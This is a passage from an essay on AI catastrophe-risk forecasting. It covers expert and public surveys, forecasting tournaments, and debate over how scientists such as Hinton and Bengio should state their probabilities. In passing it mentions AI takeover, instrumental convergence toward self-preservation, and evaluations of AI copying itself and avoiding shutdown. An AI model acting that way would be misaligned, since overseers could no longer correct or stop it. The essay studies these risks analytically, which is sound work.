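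| Risk | Catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Two scenarios are more useful to a policy maker than one, because M, the loss from a missed danger, depends on how much a warning would help. But Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

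Experts' probability estimates depend on a definition of catastrophe, and choosing that definition involves values. If $100 billion in losses and a million deaths are equally bad, a life is worth $100,000, which few people would accept. Saeri and colleagues say that the examples at each level may not be equivalent, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to a hundred million deaths than to one million. During testing they raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some AI risks already cost more than that every year. The experts could also have had different harms in mind, so a reader can't tell how much of the 21.5% is a probability of mass death.

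The format may have affected the numbers too. Someone with no idea how bad a risk will be might spread the 100 points evenly, which would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the highest averages in the table. The experts evidently didn't just do this, since an even spread gives an average severity of 3 out of 5 and the top risks averaged about 3.5. Still, a scale with fewer or more levels below catastrophe might well have produced different probabilities.

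Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold. They later write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That is a verdict, and Jeffrey would not object to it as long as readers can see the probability separately. However, the 10% covers both a million deaths and a $100 billion loss, and a limit that is reasonable for the first may not be reasonable for the second.

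### Who answers, and what the question says

People who agree to answer a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. They may also have read more about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he emailed. Only 21% knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

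Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. The causation could plausibly also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Reading a short article on AI safety during the survey changed people's views very little.

Two of Field's results are easier to understand with acceptance thresholds in mind. Field found that 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Those answers are consistent if these experts thought the probability was lower than other people say but still high enough to justify concern.

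AI Impacts has run some of the largest surveys of AI researchers. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked in three ways about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

| Wording in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
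| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second wording describes only one way the first could come true, so it can't be more probable, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The means are much closer together, and when many people round to 5% or 10%, a small shift in opinion can double the median. But the same two wordings also produced medians of 5% and 10% in 2022, so chance is probably not the whole explanation. Mentioning a loss of control may make the outcome easier to imagine.

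An earlier survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), found a similar problem with dates. Some questions asked for the year by which an event would have, say, a 50% chance of happening, and others asked for the probability that it would happen by a given year. The two forms are logically equivalent, but they got different answers on every prediction question, and the researchers averaged them. Averaging is sensible if each person has one belief that both questions measure imperfectly, but if people have no single belief, the average may not represent what anyone thinks.

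More recently, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Those answers are about what to do, and someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% could give them as readily as someone who puts it at 50%.

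### Two per cent or one in 30 million

Public estimates of extinction risk from AI can be very unstable. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described an example in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The institute asked several hundred members of the public for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. When it asked the same people again and gave them a list of eight or ten events whose low probabilities are known, the median fell to one in 30 million.

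The first answer, 2%, is 600,000 times the second, one in 30 million. Under the threshold formula, someone who gives the first answer should treat the danger as real if missing it would be more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. For someone who gives the second, missing it would have to be about 30 million times as bad.

The list may have made people's answers too low. When the institute removed the lowest probabilities from it, several people chose the lowest one remaining. Karger thinks they may have been badly calibrated, or may just have wanted to say that the risk was very low.

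One in 30 million is also hard to defend as a considered estimate once one allows for mistaken arguments, as *Probing the Improbable* recommends. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their reasons for dismissing the danger are mistaken, and would put the risk at 1% if they were. Their overall estimate should then be at least one in 100,000, which is 300 times the original figure.

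According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the institute's plans, people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible but give them too much weight once asked about them. If so, survey answers about such events partly reflect the effect of being asked, rather than beliefs people already held.

At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the list on experts or on superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. One of its employees, speaking personally, guessed that the effect would be smaller for both groups, because most of the experts already had views about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could matter, since dividing an expert's 3% by a thousand would reduce it to about one in 33,000.

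### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's best-known project is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar describes four stages in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts first made forecasts privately and later debated them in teams. Participants whose explanations their teammates found most useful won cash prizes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and Karger's interview give these medians, where a catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

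| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI, first forecast | 6% | 0.5% |
| Human extinction caused by AI, final forecast | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts in the last two rows are those who specialized in AI. Their median halved during the tournament, but Karger puts little weight on this, because news about AI safety may have been responsible and the remaining gap is large. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with the middle half of their final estimates running from 0.25% to 12%.

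The recruits may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, which suggests that part of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is in general.

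### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

The superforecasters had earned their name on questions whose answers arrive within a year or two. A proper scoring rule gives people a reason to state their credence on such questions, because everyone will still be there to collect the score. If humanity becomes extinct, nobody will pay out or lose a prize. A forecaster with credence p who reports q under the Brier score then faces a penalty only if humanity survives, and the expected penalty is

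(1 − p)q².

This is smallest at q = 0 for any p below 1. It is the weighted formula from earlier with the weight on catastrophe set to zero. Anyone who cared only about the score would therefore report zero risk. The tournament's estimates were well above zero, so the participants evidently had other motives, such as honesty or the wish to persuade their teammates.

Forecasts of catastrophes that leave survivors can in principle be scored, but few people will change a forecast today for a prize in 2100. The institute therefore tried substitutes, such as asking people to predict each other's forecasts, in the hope that those who understood the opposing arguments would do it best. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that, among superforecasters, the best fifth at this task put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth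 put it at 7%. For experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

This may show that people who understand both sides tend to worry less. But people who assume that everyone shares their view will also predict well if that view is common, and badly if they are among the few who say 30%. Predicting others' answers is also different from stating your own credence. If Ada believes 5% and expects the others to say 1%, her best prediction is 1%. The two tasks are easy to confuse. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an early report from a later project after readers found an error about a question framed this way, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

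Another substitute is a person's record on short-range questions. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

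Both groups had also been too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off there. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The results therefore don't show that the experts were right about extinction.

### What the two sides disagreed about

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical work on their disagreement for eight weeks. All the concerned participants were domain experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

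Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Its answer was expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

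Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at almost all economically relevant cognitive work. They disagreed about what would follow:

- The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.
- The sceptics thought it less likely that AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, and more likely that killing everyone would remain difficult.
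- They also expected society to respond better to the danger.

The two groups reached these views from different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with sceptics giving a broader set of very bad outcomes a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%.

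All of these are disagreements about what will happen. Many of the sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high, whereas people who minded less about extinction should have been relaxed about such small probabilities. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to treat a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying differently from a 25% chance. On this evidence, the sceptics thought catastrophe unlikely but would accept only a small risk of it, so some of them might have reached the same verdict as the people they were arguing with.

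### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute now questions LEAP, a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026, including the median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| By | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
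|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Two experts who agree about everything except the speed of progress could differ fivefold in their estimates of the risk this century. Superforecasters were less worried than experts about larger disasters but more worried about smaller ones. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

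*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts gave a 0.3% chance of the larger catastrophe by 2030, without any assumption about speed. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone by the same year. Much of the gap comes from the definitions, since 10% of humanity is about 800 million people and the Delphi threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion. But the definitions may not explain all of it, because LEAP's experts put the chance that AI would cause even the smaller kind of event by 2031 at one in four at most. Part of the remaining difference may come from the Delphi panel's counting of intangible harms, and part from its use of means, which a few very high answers can raise.

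The institute also publishes weekly risk forecasts by AI models, which can answer the same question in many forms without fatigue. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to find out how far this success extends to unusual ones. Questions about human extinction are among the most unusual, and no one can score a model's answers to them either.

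### Noise, values or no settled credence

Measurement error probably explains some of the instability in these surveys, since people round their answers and read questions carelessly. On the tournament's resolved questions, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, as expected if individual errors partly cancel out. But random errors scatter answers in both directions, so they don't readily explain why the list of low probabilities moved the public's median 600,000-fold.

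The best explanation for the public's answers seems to be that most people had no settled probability in mind. They may have thought that extinction was possible but very unlikely, and then looked for a number to express that verdict. That number would be about 2% for people thinking in percentages, and about one in 30 million for people who had just read about lightning strikes. Error costs could influence such an answer indirectly, because a person who thinks the risk is worth worrying about may pick a number that sounds worrying.

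*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all its questions, experts' own uncertainty accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other half. So experts are often very unsure, but someone can be unsure about the future and still have a definite credence. The 22 people in the 2023 project gave much the same answers after two months of argument, and they probably wouldn't have if they had made up their numbers on the spot. They might have been sticking to positions they were known for, though, and nobody seems to have shown that their numbers would stay the same in a different format.

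There is little direct evidence that value judgements are hidden in the probability estimates. A list of unlikely events doesn't change how bad extinction would be, so error costs alone can't explain the list's effect on estimates. If fear of missing a catastrophe had inflated everyone's estimates, sceptics who considered 1% far too high would have had a reason to say more than 0.12%.

Field's survey offers weak evidence in the other direction. Experts who wanted AI that surpasses the best human scientists to arrive soon tended to agree that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale. Those who never wanted it built averaged 1.8. Wanting such AI may lead people to believe it can be controlled, but that belief is also a good reason to want it. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varied the costs of error, and none of these surveys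 did that.

### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not use such estimates at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they list three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic: past cases, which insurers use; a physical model, which astronomers use for asteroids; and personal judgment. They argue that extinction by AI resembles nothing that has happened before and that no such model exists for it. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, which a guess does not provide. They do not object to forecasting as an academic activity.

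They argue that a good track record would not help, because scoring hardly penalizes people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never says less than 1%. By their calculation, the Brier score would need on the order of a trillion questions to show reliably that the first is better.

That figure is so large mainly because they have the two forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences between the questions outweigh the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough. If all the questions are about events with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Karger suggests testing people on questions of this kind, such as the chance of being killed by lightning. This would show who estimates small probabilities well, although Narayanan and Kapoor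 could fairly reply that skill on such questions may not carry over to AI.

They also argue that forecasters have an incentive to aim high. Under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so they say a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should choose one near the top. But they acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the mean of the range. If Ben finds 0.01%, 0.1% and 3% equally plausible, the mean is about 1%, ten times the middle value. Although this looks cautious, it is also the right number for a decision, because expected losses depend on the mean.

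One reader replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they could be confident of that. Karger defends forecasting on the grounds that officials who debate AI policy already assume the risk is big enough to matter, and that stating a number lets others see where they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a range of possible estimates, including a negligible one. This is good advice when such policies exist, but a government deciding on a costly policy still needs some idea of how probable the danger is.

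### Low prior or high threshold

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of evidence is asymmetric. In their view, because people use high estimates to argue for restrictions, those people must answer the charge that the estimates are too high, but possible reasons the estimates are too low can be set aside. Others put the burden on people who dismiss the danger, as Cappelen and colleagues do with their survival stories.

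A demand for strong evidence, like Andreessen's for extraordinary proof, can come from a low prior or from a high acceptance threshold. Let p be someone's prior and t their threshold. By Bayes' rule, they will accept that the danger is real only if the evidence is more than L times as likely when it is real as when it isn't, where

L = [t/(1 − t)] ÷ [p/(1 − p)].

Suppose Ada starts at a probability of 0.1% and has a threshold of 1%. She needs evidence with a likelihood ratio, L, of about 10. Someone who starts at 1% and has a threshold of about 9% needs equally strong evidence. Ada needs it because she finds catastrophe improbable, and the other person needs it because they think false alarms do a lot of harm.

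Varying the policy under consideration can distinguish a low prior about AI catastrophe from a high threshold for action. The prior should stay the same whether a government is considering a research grant or a ban, whereas the threshold should fall when a false alarm would do less harm. By this test, the sceptics in the 2023 project had low priors. They doubted that the world would change so fast, but thought that even a 1% risk would call for a strong response.

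Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification is much more like a threshold. They say that explanation matters most when policies are costly, and that forecasts need less justification when governments are only preparing for economic disruption. They also compare forecasts of AI catastrophe to an unsupported prediction that aliens will land, which sounds like an appeal to a low prior. But if they are right that nobody can justify a probability of extinction from AI, then nobody can justify a very low one either. Their position then rests on a judgment that restricting AI needlessly would be worse than waiting for better evidence. Someone who feared extinction more than overregulation could accept everything they say about the surveys and still disagree with that judgment.

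## Probabilities that scientists state in public

Most people who answer surveys about AI risk know their answer will be one among hundreds. A famous scientist who gives a probability in an interview can expect to see it in a headline, and so has a reason to think about what readers will do with it. Ben, who believed 5% but said 1% for fear of starting a panic, was an imaginary case. Real cases are hard to study because people usually keep their credences private, but Geoffrey Hinton has given two different probabilities and explained why they differ.

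### Hinton's two numbers

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI ever since. In a recorded Q&A in 2024, he put the risk of "the existential threat" at more than 50%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that argues against building superintelligence, quotes the remark. Hinton added that he did not usually give this figure, because other people think the risk is lower. After he took into account "the opinions of everybody I know", his estimate was something like 10 to 20%.

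The lower figure is some kind of group average, but it may also be Hinton's credence. Perhaps he thinks the arguments alone support more than 50%, but believes 10 to 20% after allowing for the chance that his colleagues are right. Or perhaps he still believes more than 50% and reports the group's view out of modesty. His credence is whichever number he would use to make a decision, and we can't tell from the remark which one that is. Neither reading involves error costs, because if Hinton were adjusting his number to avoid missing a danger, he would have raised it rather than lowered it.

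Hinton's public estimate has hardly changed since. He put it at "10% to 20%" on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024, according to ZME Science. In April 2025 he gave the same range for the chance that AI will take over, but called it "just a wild guess", TechSpot reports. At a session that July, he put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* In September 2026, on the BBC's *Newsnight*, he broadly agreed with an Anthropic researcher who had given AI a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. He thought 10% "a not unreasonable estimate", Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. He also said that nobody knew how to estimate the risk, but that 1% would be silly, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

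These figures are for different events. AI could take over without killing everyone, and ten years is much shorter than "the coming decades", so 10% was a more alarming estimate on *Newsnight* than it would have been in 2024. Hinton also told the programme that he had once expected such a disaster to be 30 to 50 years away and now thought it might be ten years or less. One would expect his credence to have changed along with his timeline, though good and bad news may have cancelled each other out. It seems more likely that "10 to 20%" has become his usual way of saying that the risk is serious.

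He said almost as much in October 2026, after Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the figure "not grounded on science". *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply that he wasn't predicting anything specific and was pointing to a serious risk. He added that nobody would get on a bus that had a 10% chance of crashing. That is a call to act, and it depends on a threshold for acceptable risk. Waiting for another bus is a minor inconvenience, so the comparison would have worked just as well with 2%, and it is weak evidence that Hinton believes 10%. Slowing AI down would be a much greater sacrifice than missing a bus, but at a credence of 10% a precaution is worthwhile if a missed danger would be more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, and most people would say that about extinction.

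Hinton calls 1% silly, which he would have no grounds to do if he had no idea of the probability. The interviewer in *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'* therefore goes too far in treating Hinton's 10 to 20% as a way of saying that he has no more idea than anyone else.

### Deferring to colleagues and shading for effect

If well-informed colleagues have considered the same arguments and found them less convincing, that is evidence that Hinton has made a mistake. How much he should adjust depends on how well, and how independently of one another, they have thought about the arguments. It also depends on how he combines the numbers. Suppose one researcher's own estimate is 50% and four equally competent colleagues each estimate 5%. The mean of the five estimates is 14%, which is within Hinton's range, but the median is 5%.

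Deference can make a researcher's credence more accurate and still mislead anyone who collects published numbers. If all five researchers publish the results of their own reasoning, a reader who averages them gets 14%. If the worried researcher, whose own estimate is 50%, defers and publishes 14% while the others publish 5%, the average falls to 6.8% because the four colleagues' opinions are counted twice. If all five defer and publish 14%, the average is 14% again, but the reader may mistake one pooled opinion for five independent ones and can't see that anybody thought 50%. An expert can prevent both errors by publishing both their own estimate and the one they reach after deferring, as Hinton did in 2024.

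Shading for effect means choosing a number to influence listeners. It differs from deference in what would make the expert change the number. An expert who defers should raise the number when colleagues become more worried, but give the same number to every audience. One who shades it to sound reasonable may say 15% on television and 50% among friends. Hinton's 2024 explanation fits either, because other people's lower estimates could be evidence that he is wrong or a reason to fear looking like a crank.

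Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, alleges that shading is common. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and could have heard such remarks, but we can't infer from fear and careful phrasing what probabilities these people had in mind.

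Others suspected shading in the opposite direction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many saw this as either a blunder or an attempt to market Anthropic through fear, weeks before the company sold shares to the public. Hubinger presented the figure as his own view, so on its face it is a credence. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, notes that Hubinger thought the risk from current systems was low and that the 10% was about future ones.

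### Bengio's threshold and Christiano's sums

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has stated his probability of catastrophe separately from the level of risk he finds unacceptable. If Anyone Builds It records that in 2023 he put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at around 20% and said he would be much happier if somebody could persuade him not to worry. In October 2025 he told The Wall Street Journal that extinction would be so bad that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable.

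The 1% is not an estimate of anything. It is an acceptance threshold, and it implies that missing the danger would be at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Keeping it apart from the 20% makes Bengio's position easier to assess. A critic who thinks he overestimates the danger fivefold can replace 20% with 4% and see that his verdict would be the same. The critic would have to dispute his values, or show that the estimate is out by a factor of about 20. (Bengio's 20% was for catastrophe and his 1% for extinction, so the real margin may be smaller.)

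Jeffrey would ask which action the 1% is a threshold for. *If Anyone Builds It* does name an action, shutting down the whole field, and says that even a 5% chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify it.

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent a standard method of training AI models on human feedback, explained how his numbers fit together in a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*. Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that by then humanity has irreversibly messed up its future. The parts add up as follows:

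- The 20% consists of 11% for deaths from an AI takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as more destructive wars.
- The 46% consists of 22% for a takeover, whether or not it kills most people, the same 9% for other deaths, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia.

These are credences, and listing them by outcome makes them more useful than a single p(doom). Readers who care only about mass death can use the 20%, and those who would also count a dystopia can use the 46%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which leaves readers to guess what would qualify. But Christiano doesn't explain in his list why a takeover gets 22% and not 10%. He also warned that his numbers changed from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure.

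Chivers reports that when Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That sounds more urgent than the 2023 post, but without a number, readers can't tell how much his estimate has changed.

### Three rules for advisers

Blessenohl and Sarikaya (2022), in *Science advice*, compare three rules for what scientists morally ought to say when policy makers ask for advice:

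- **Precision:** say what you have a high credence in.
- **Policy:** say whatever you expect to have the best policy consequences.
- **Accuracy:** say whatever you expect to make the listener's credences most accurate.

The rules lead to different answers when listeners don't take numbers at face value. Suppose Ada's credence in AI catastrophe is 5%, and she is advising a minister. She knows that he subtracts five percentage points from any figure he hears and will regulate AI only if the result is above 10%. Ada's own threshold for regulation is 1%, and Ben's is 20%.

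| Rule | What the adviser says | What the minister then believes |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 5% | 0% |
| Policy, with Ada's values | 20% | 15%, so he regulates |
| Policy, with Ben's values | 5% | 0%, so he does not |
| Accuracy | 10% | 5% |

Under Precision, Ada reports her credence and the minister misunderstands it. Blessenohl and Sarikaya think it implausible that scientists must state their uncertainty even when they know this will confuse people. They cite research by Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, who found that policy makers tend to ignore information about how uncertain an estimate is. They also cite Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic, who observed in 1995 that people seem to find very low estimates of risk less credible.

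Ada has a 95% credence that AI will *not* cause a catastrophe. If 95% counts as high, Precision also doesn't stop her from saying flatly that it won't, and the minister would be no better informed. Whether 95% counts as high is Rudner's question again, and Ada can avoid it only by stating just the probabilities, as Jeffrey recommended.

Under Policy, Ada and Ben give the minister figures that differ by a factor of four, although they agree about all the evidence. Shading can also lower the number, since Ben would have a reason to say "zero" if the minister overreacted to small risks. Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions* that Huang called predictions of AI doom "hurtful", a complaint about the effects of making them that has no bearing on whether they are true.

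Blessenohl and Sarikaya object that Policy is undemocratic. A minister can listen to a campaigner's moral argument and reject it, but when an adviser's moral judgment has shaped a factual claim, the minister can avoid its influence only by ignoring scientists, which isn't realistic. We also can't count on different advisers' values to cancel out, since in one American survey 81% of scientists were Democrats or leaned that way, compared with 52% of the public.

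Ada might answer that democratic procedure matters less than human survival. Blessenohl and Sarikaya do set aside extreme cases, in which a statement would lead to atrocities. But many people who study AI catastrophe think their subject is an extreme case, and if all of them misreported their numbers, ministers would learn to discount every warning, including the accurate ones. So even someone who cares only about consequences has a strong reason to report honestly, unless no later warning will be needed.

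Aiming for accuracy avoids the democratic objection, because Ada only has to predict how the minister will react, not consider how bad a catastrophe would be. She expects his credence to be most accurate, by the Brier score, when it equals her own, so she should say "10%" to leave him at 5%. But "10%" misreports what she thinks, and Blessenohl and Sarikaya acknowledge that their favoured rule seems to require lies in some cases. They defend simplifications by comparing them to a public lecture on black holes, where the audience knows that the astrophysicist will leave out complications. That comparison doesn't seem to cover Ada's case, since a minister who asks for her probability expects the real one.

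She should first look for a true statement that satisfies both Precision and Accuracy. She could tell the minister that the chance is a little lower than that of tossing four heads in a row, which is about 6%. If he then puts the chance near 5%, the statement satisfies both.

The forecast may also affect the outcome. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to single p(doom) figures partly because they don't distinguish people who think humanity can't prevent a catastrophe from people who think it can but won't. If the public mistakes the second group for the first, it may give up, and the prediction could fulfil itself. Ada can reduce this danger, without distorting any estimate, by giving one probability for a world that takes precautions and another for a world that doesn't.

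### Speaking to everyone at once

Hinton speaks to a large and varied audience rather than to one minister. According to Axios, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty among AI researchers, while other people hear it as they would if Boeing's head of safety said the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

Ada can't correct for both kinds of listener. Suppose half her audience hears 5% as zero, and the other half, already alarmed, hears it as 15%. If she says 10%, the first half ends up at 5%, as she intended, but the second half might end up at 30%. She would then expect the average Brier penalty from these mistaken credences to be five times what it would have been if she had said 5%. So under the Accuracy rule she should give the honest number here, even though the same rule favored an inflated one for the minister.

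The philosopher Stephen John's *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion about the consequences of error, using research on whether neonicotinoid insecticides harm bees as its main example. John accepts that a scientist advising one client on a known decision may consider how mistakes would affect that client. But a public claim reaches farmers, beekeepers, regulators and manufacturers, who would lose different things if it were wrong. A scientist who sets the standard of evidence to suit the beekeepers fails the farmers, and if each scientist sets a different standard, the public can't tell how much evidence supports any claim. John therefore recommends a fixed, high standard for public claims, so that people can rely on them whatever they have at stake. His reasons for keeping the consequences of particular errors out of public claims are partly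 ethical, based on what scientists owe to a varied public.

This fits Jeffrey's example of the physician and the veterinarian well, but a high standard would leave scientists with little to say about AI catastrophe, since neither "AI will cause a catastrophe" nor "AI will not" would meet it. Hinton's remark that 1% would be silly is more modest because it only sets a lower limit, but even that is in dispute, since the median superforecaster put extinction from AI well below 1%. If scientists say nothing, many people will take their silence to mean that there is nothing to worry about. Ada can still say "my estimate is 5%, and other careful people say anything from well under 1% to over 50%", which people can use whether or not they share her values.

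In a 2018 paper that Blessenohl and Sarikaya quote, John argues that scientists should at least sometimes make whichever assertion will get listeners to accept a claim those listeners have an epistemic interest in believing, even if the assertion isn't exactly what the scientists believe.

### What a listener can recover

A shaded number does no harm to someone who knows how to undo the shading. The weights of 9 to 1 that turned Ada's 5% into 32% multiplied her odds (the probability of a catastrophe divided by the probability of none) by nine. A listener who knows the weights can divide the odds by nine, recover the 5%, and apply a different threshold to it.

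If she hides the weights, the listener can't work out her credence from the published figure. A listener who thinks the weights could be anything from 1 to 1 up to 99 to 1 can infer only that her credence is between 0.5% and 32%. The figure is then almost useless to someone whose threshold is 10%, and someone who doesn't suspect shading will count the harm twice.

Even then, a listener can learn something from changes in Ada's published number. If Ada always uses the same weights and the number rises from 32% to 49%, the published odds have doubled, so the listener can infer that Ada has seen evidence that doubled her own odds of catastrophe. The listener can't tell whether Ada's credence went from 5% to about 10% or from 0.5% to 1%. If Ada also changes the weights to suit the news or the audience, even the trend is unreliable.

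A listener can undo deference in much the same way. If a researcher says "14%, which is the mean of my own figure and the 5% that each of my four colleagues gave", we can calculate that the researcher's own figure was 50%. Nobody can do this without the colleagues' numbers and the method of averaging, so we know Hinton's own, higher figure only because he once stated it.

Few people who shade a number follow a formula. Heather Douglas has argued that scientists should be open about the values that influence their claims, but Blessenohl and Sarikaya doubt that policy makers could use this information to subtract the influence, because moral judgments can affect a claim in too many ways and policy makers are not experts on the subject. If Ada admits that she "leaned towards caution", the minister still doesn't know whether to divide her odds by two or by twenty. She could instead report her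 unshaded estimate of 5% and add that she thinks a 5% risk is far too high to accept.

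## Flat claims that AI will or will not cause catastrophe

Some of the best-known statements about AI risk contain no probability at all. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue for the claim in the title. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity. These cases seem to fit Rudner's argument best, because each speaker has apparently decided that the evidence is strong enough. But a flat claim can also be shorthand for a credence very close to 0 or 1. It can also come from someone much less sure, who treats the claim as settled because the opposite mistake would be worse, and sometimes it is a call for a policy.

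The table applies the threshold formula to several credences. It shows how much worse a missed danger must be than a false alarm before it makes sense to treat the danger as real.

| Credence in catastrophe | Treat the danger as real if missing it would be more than |
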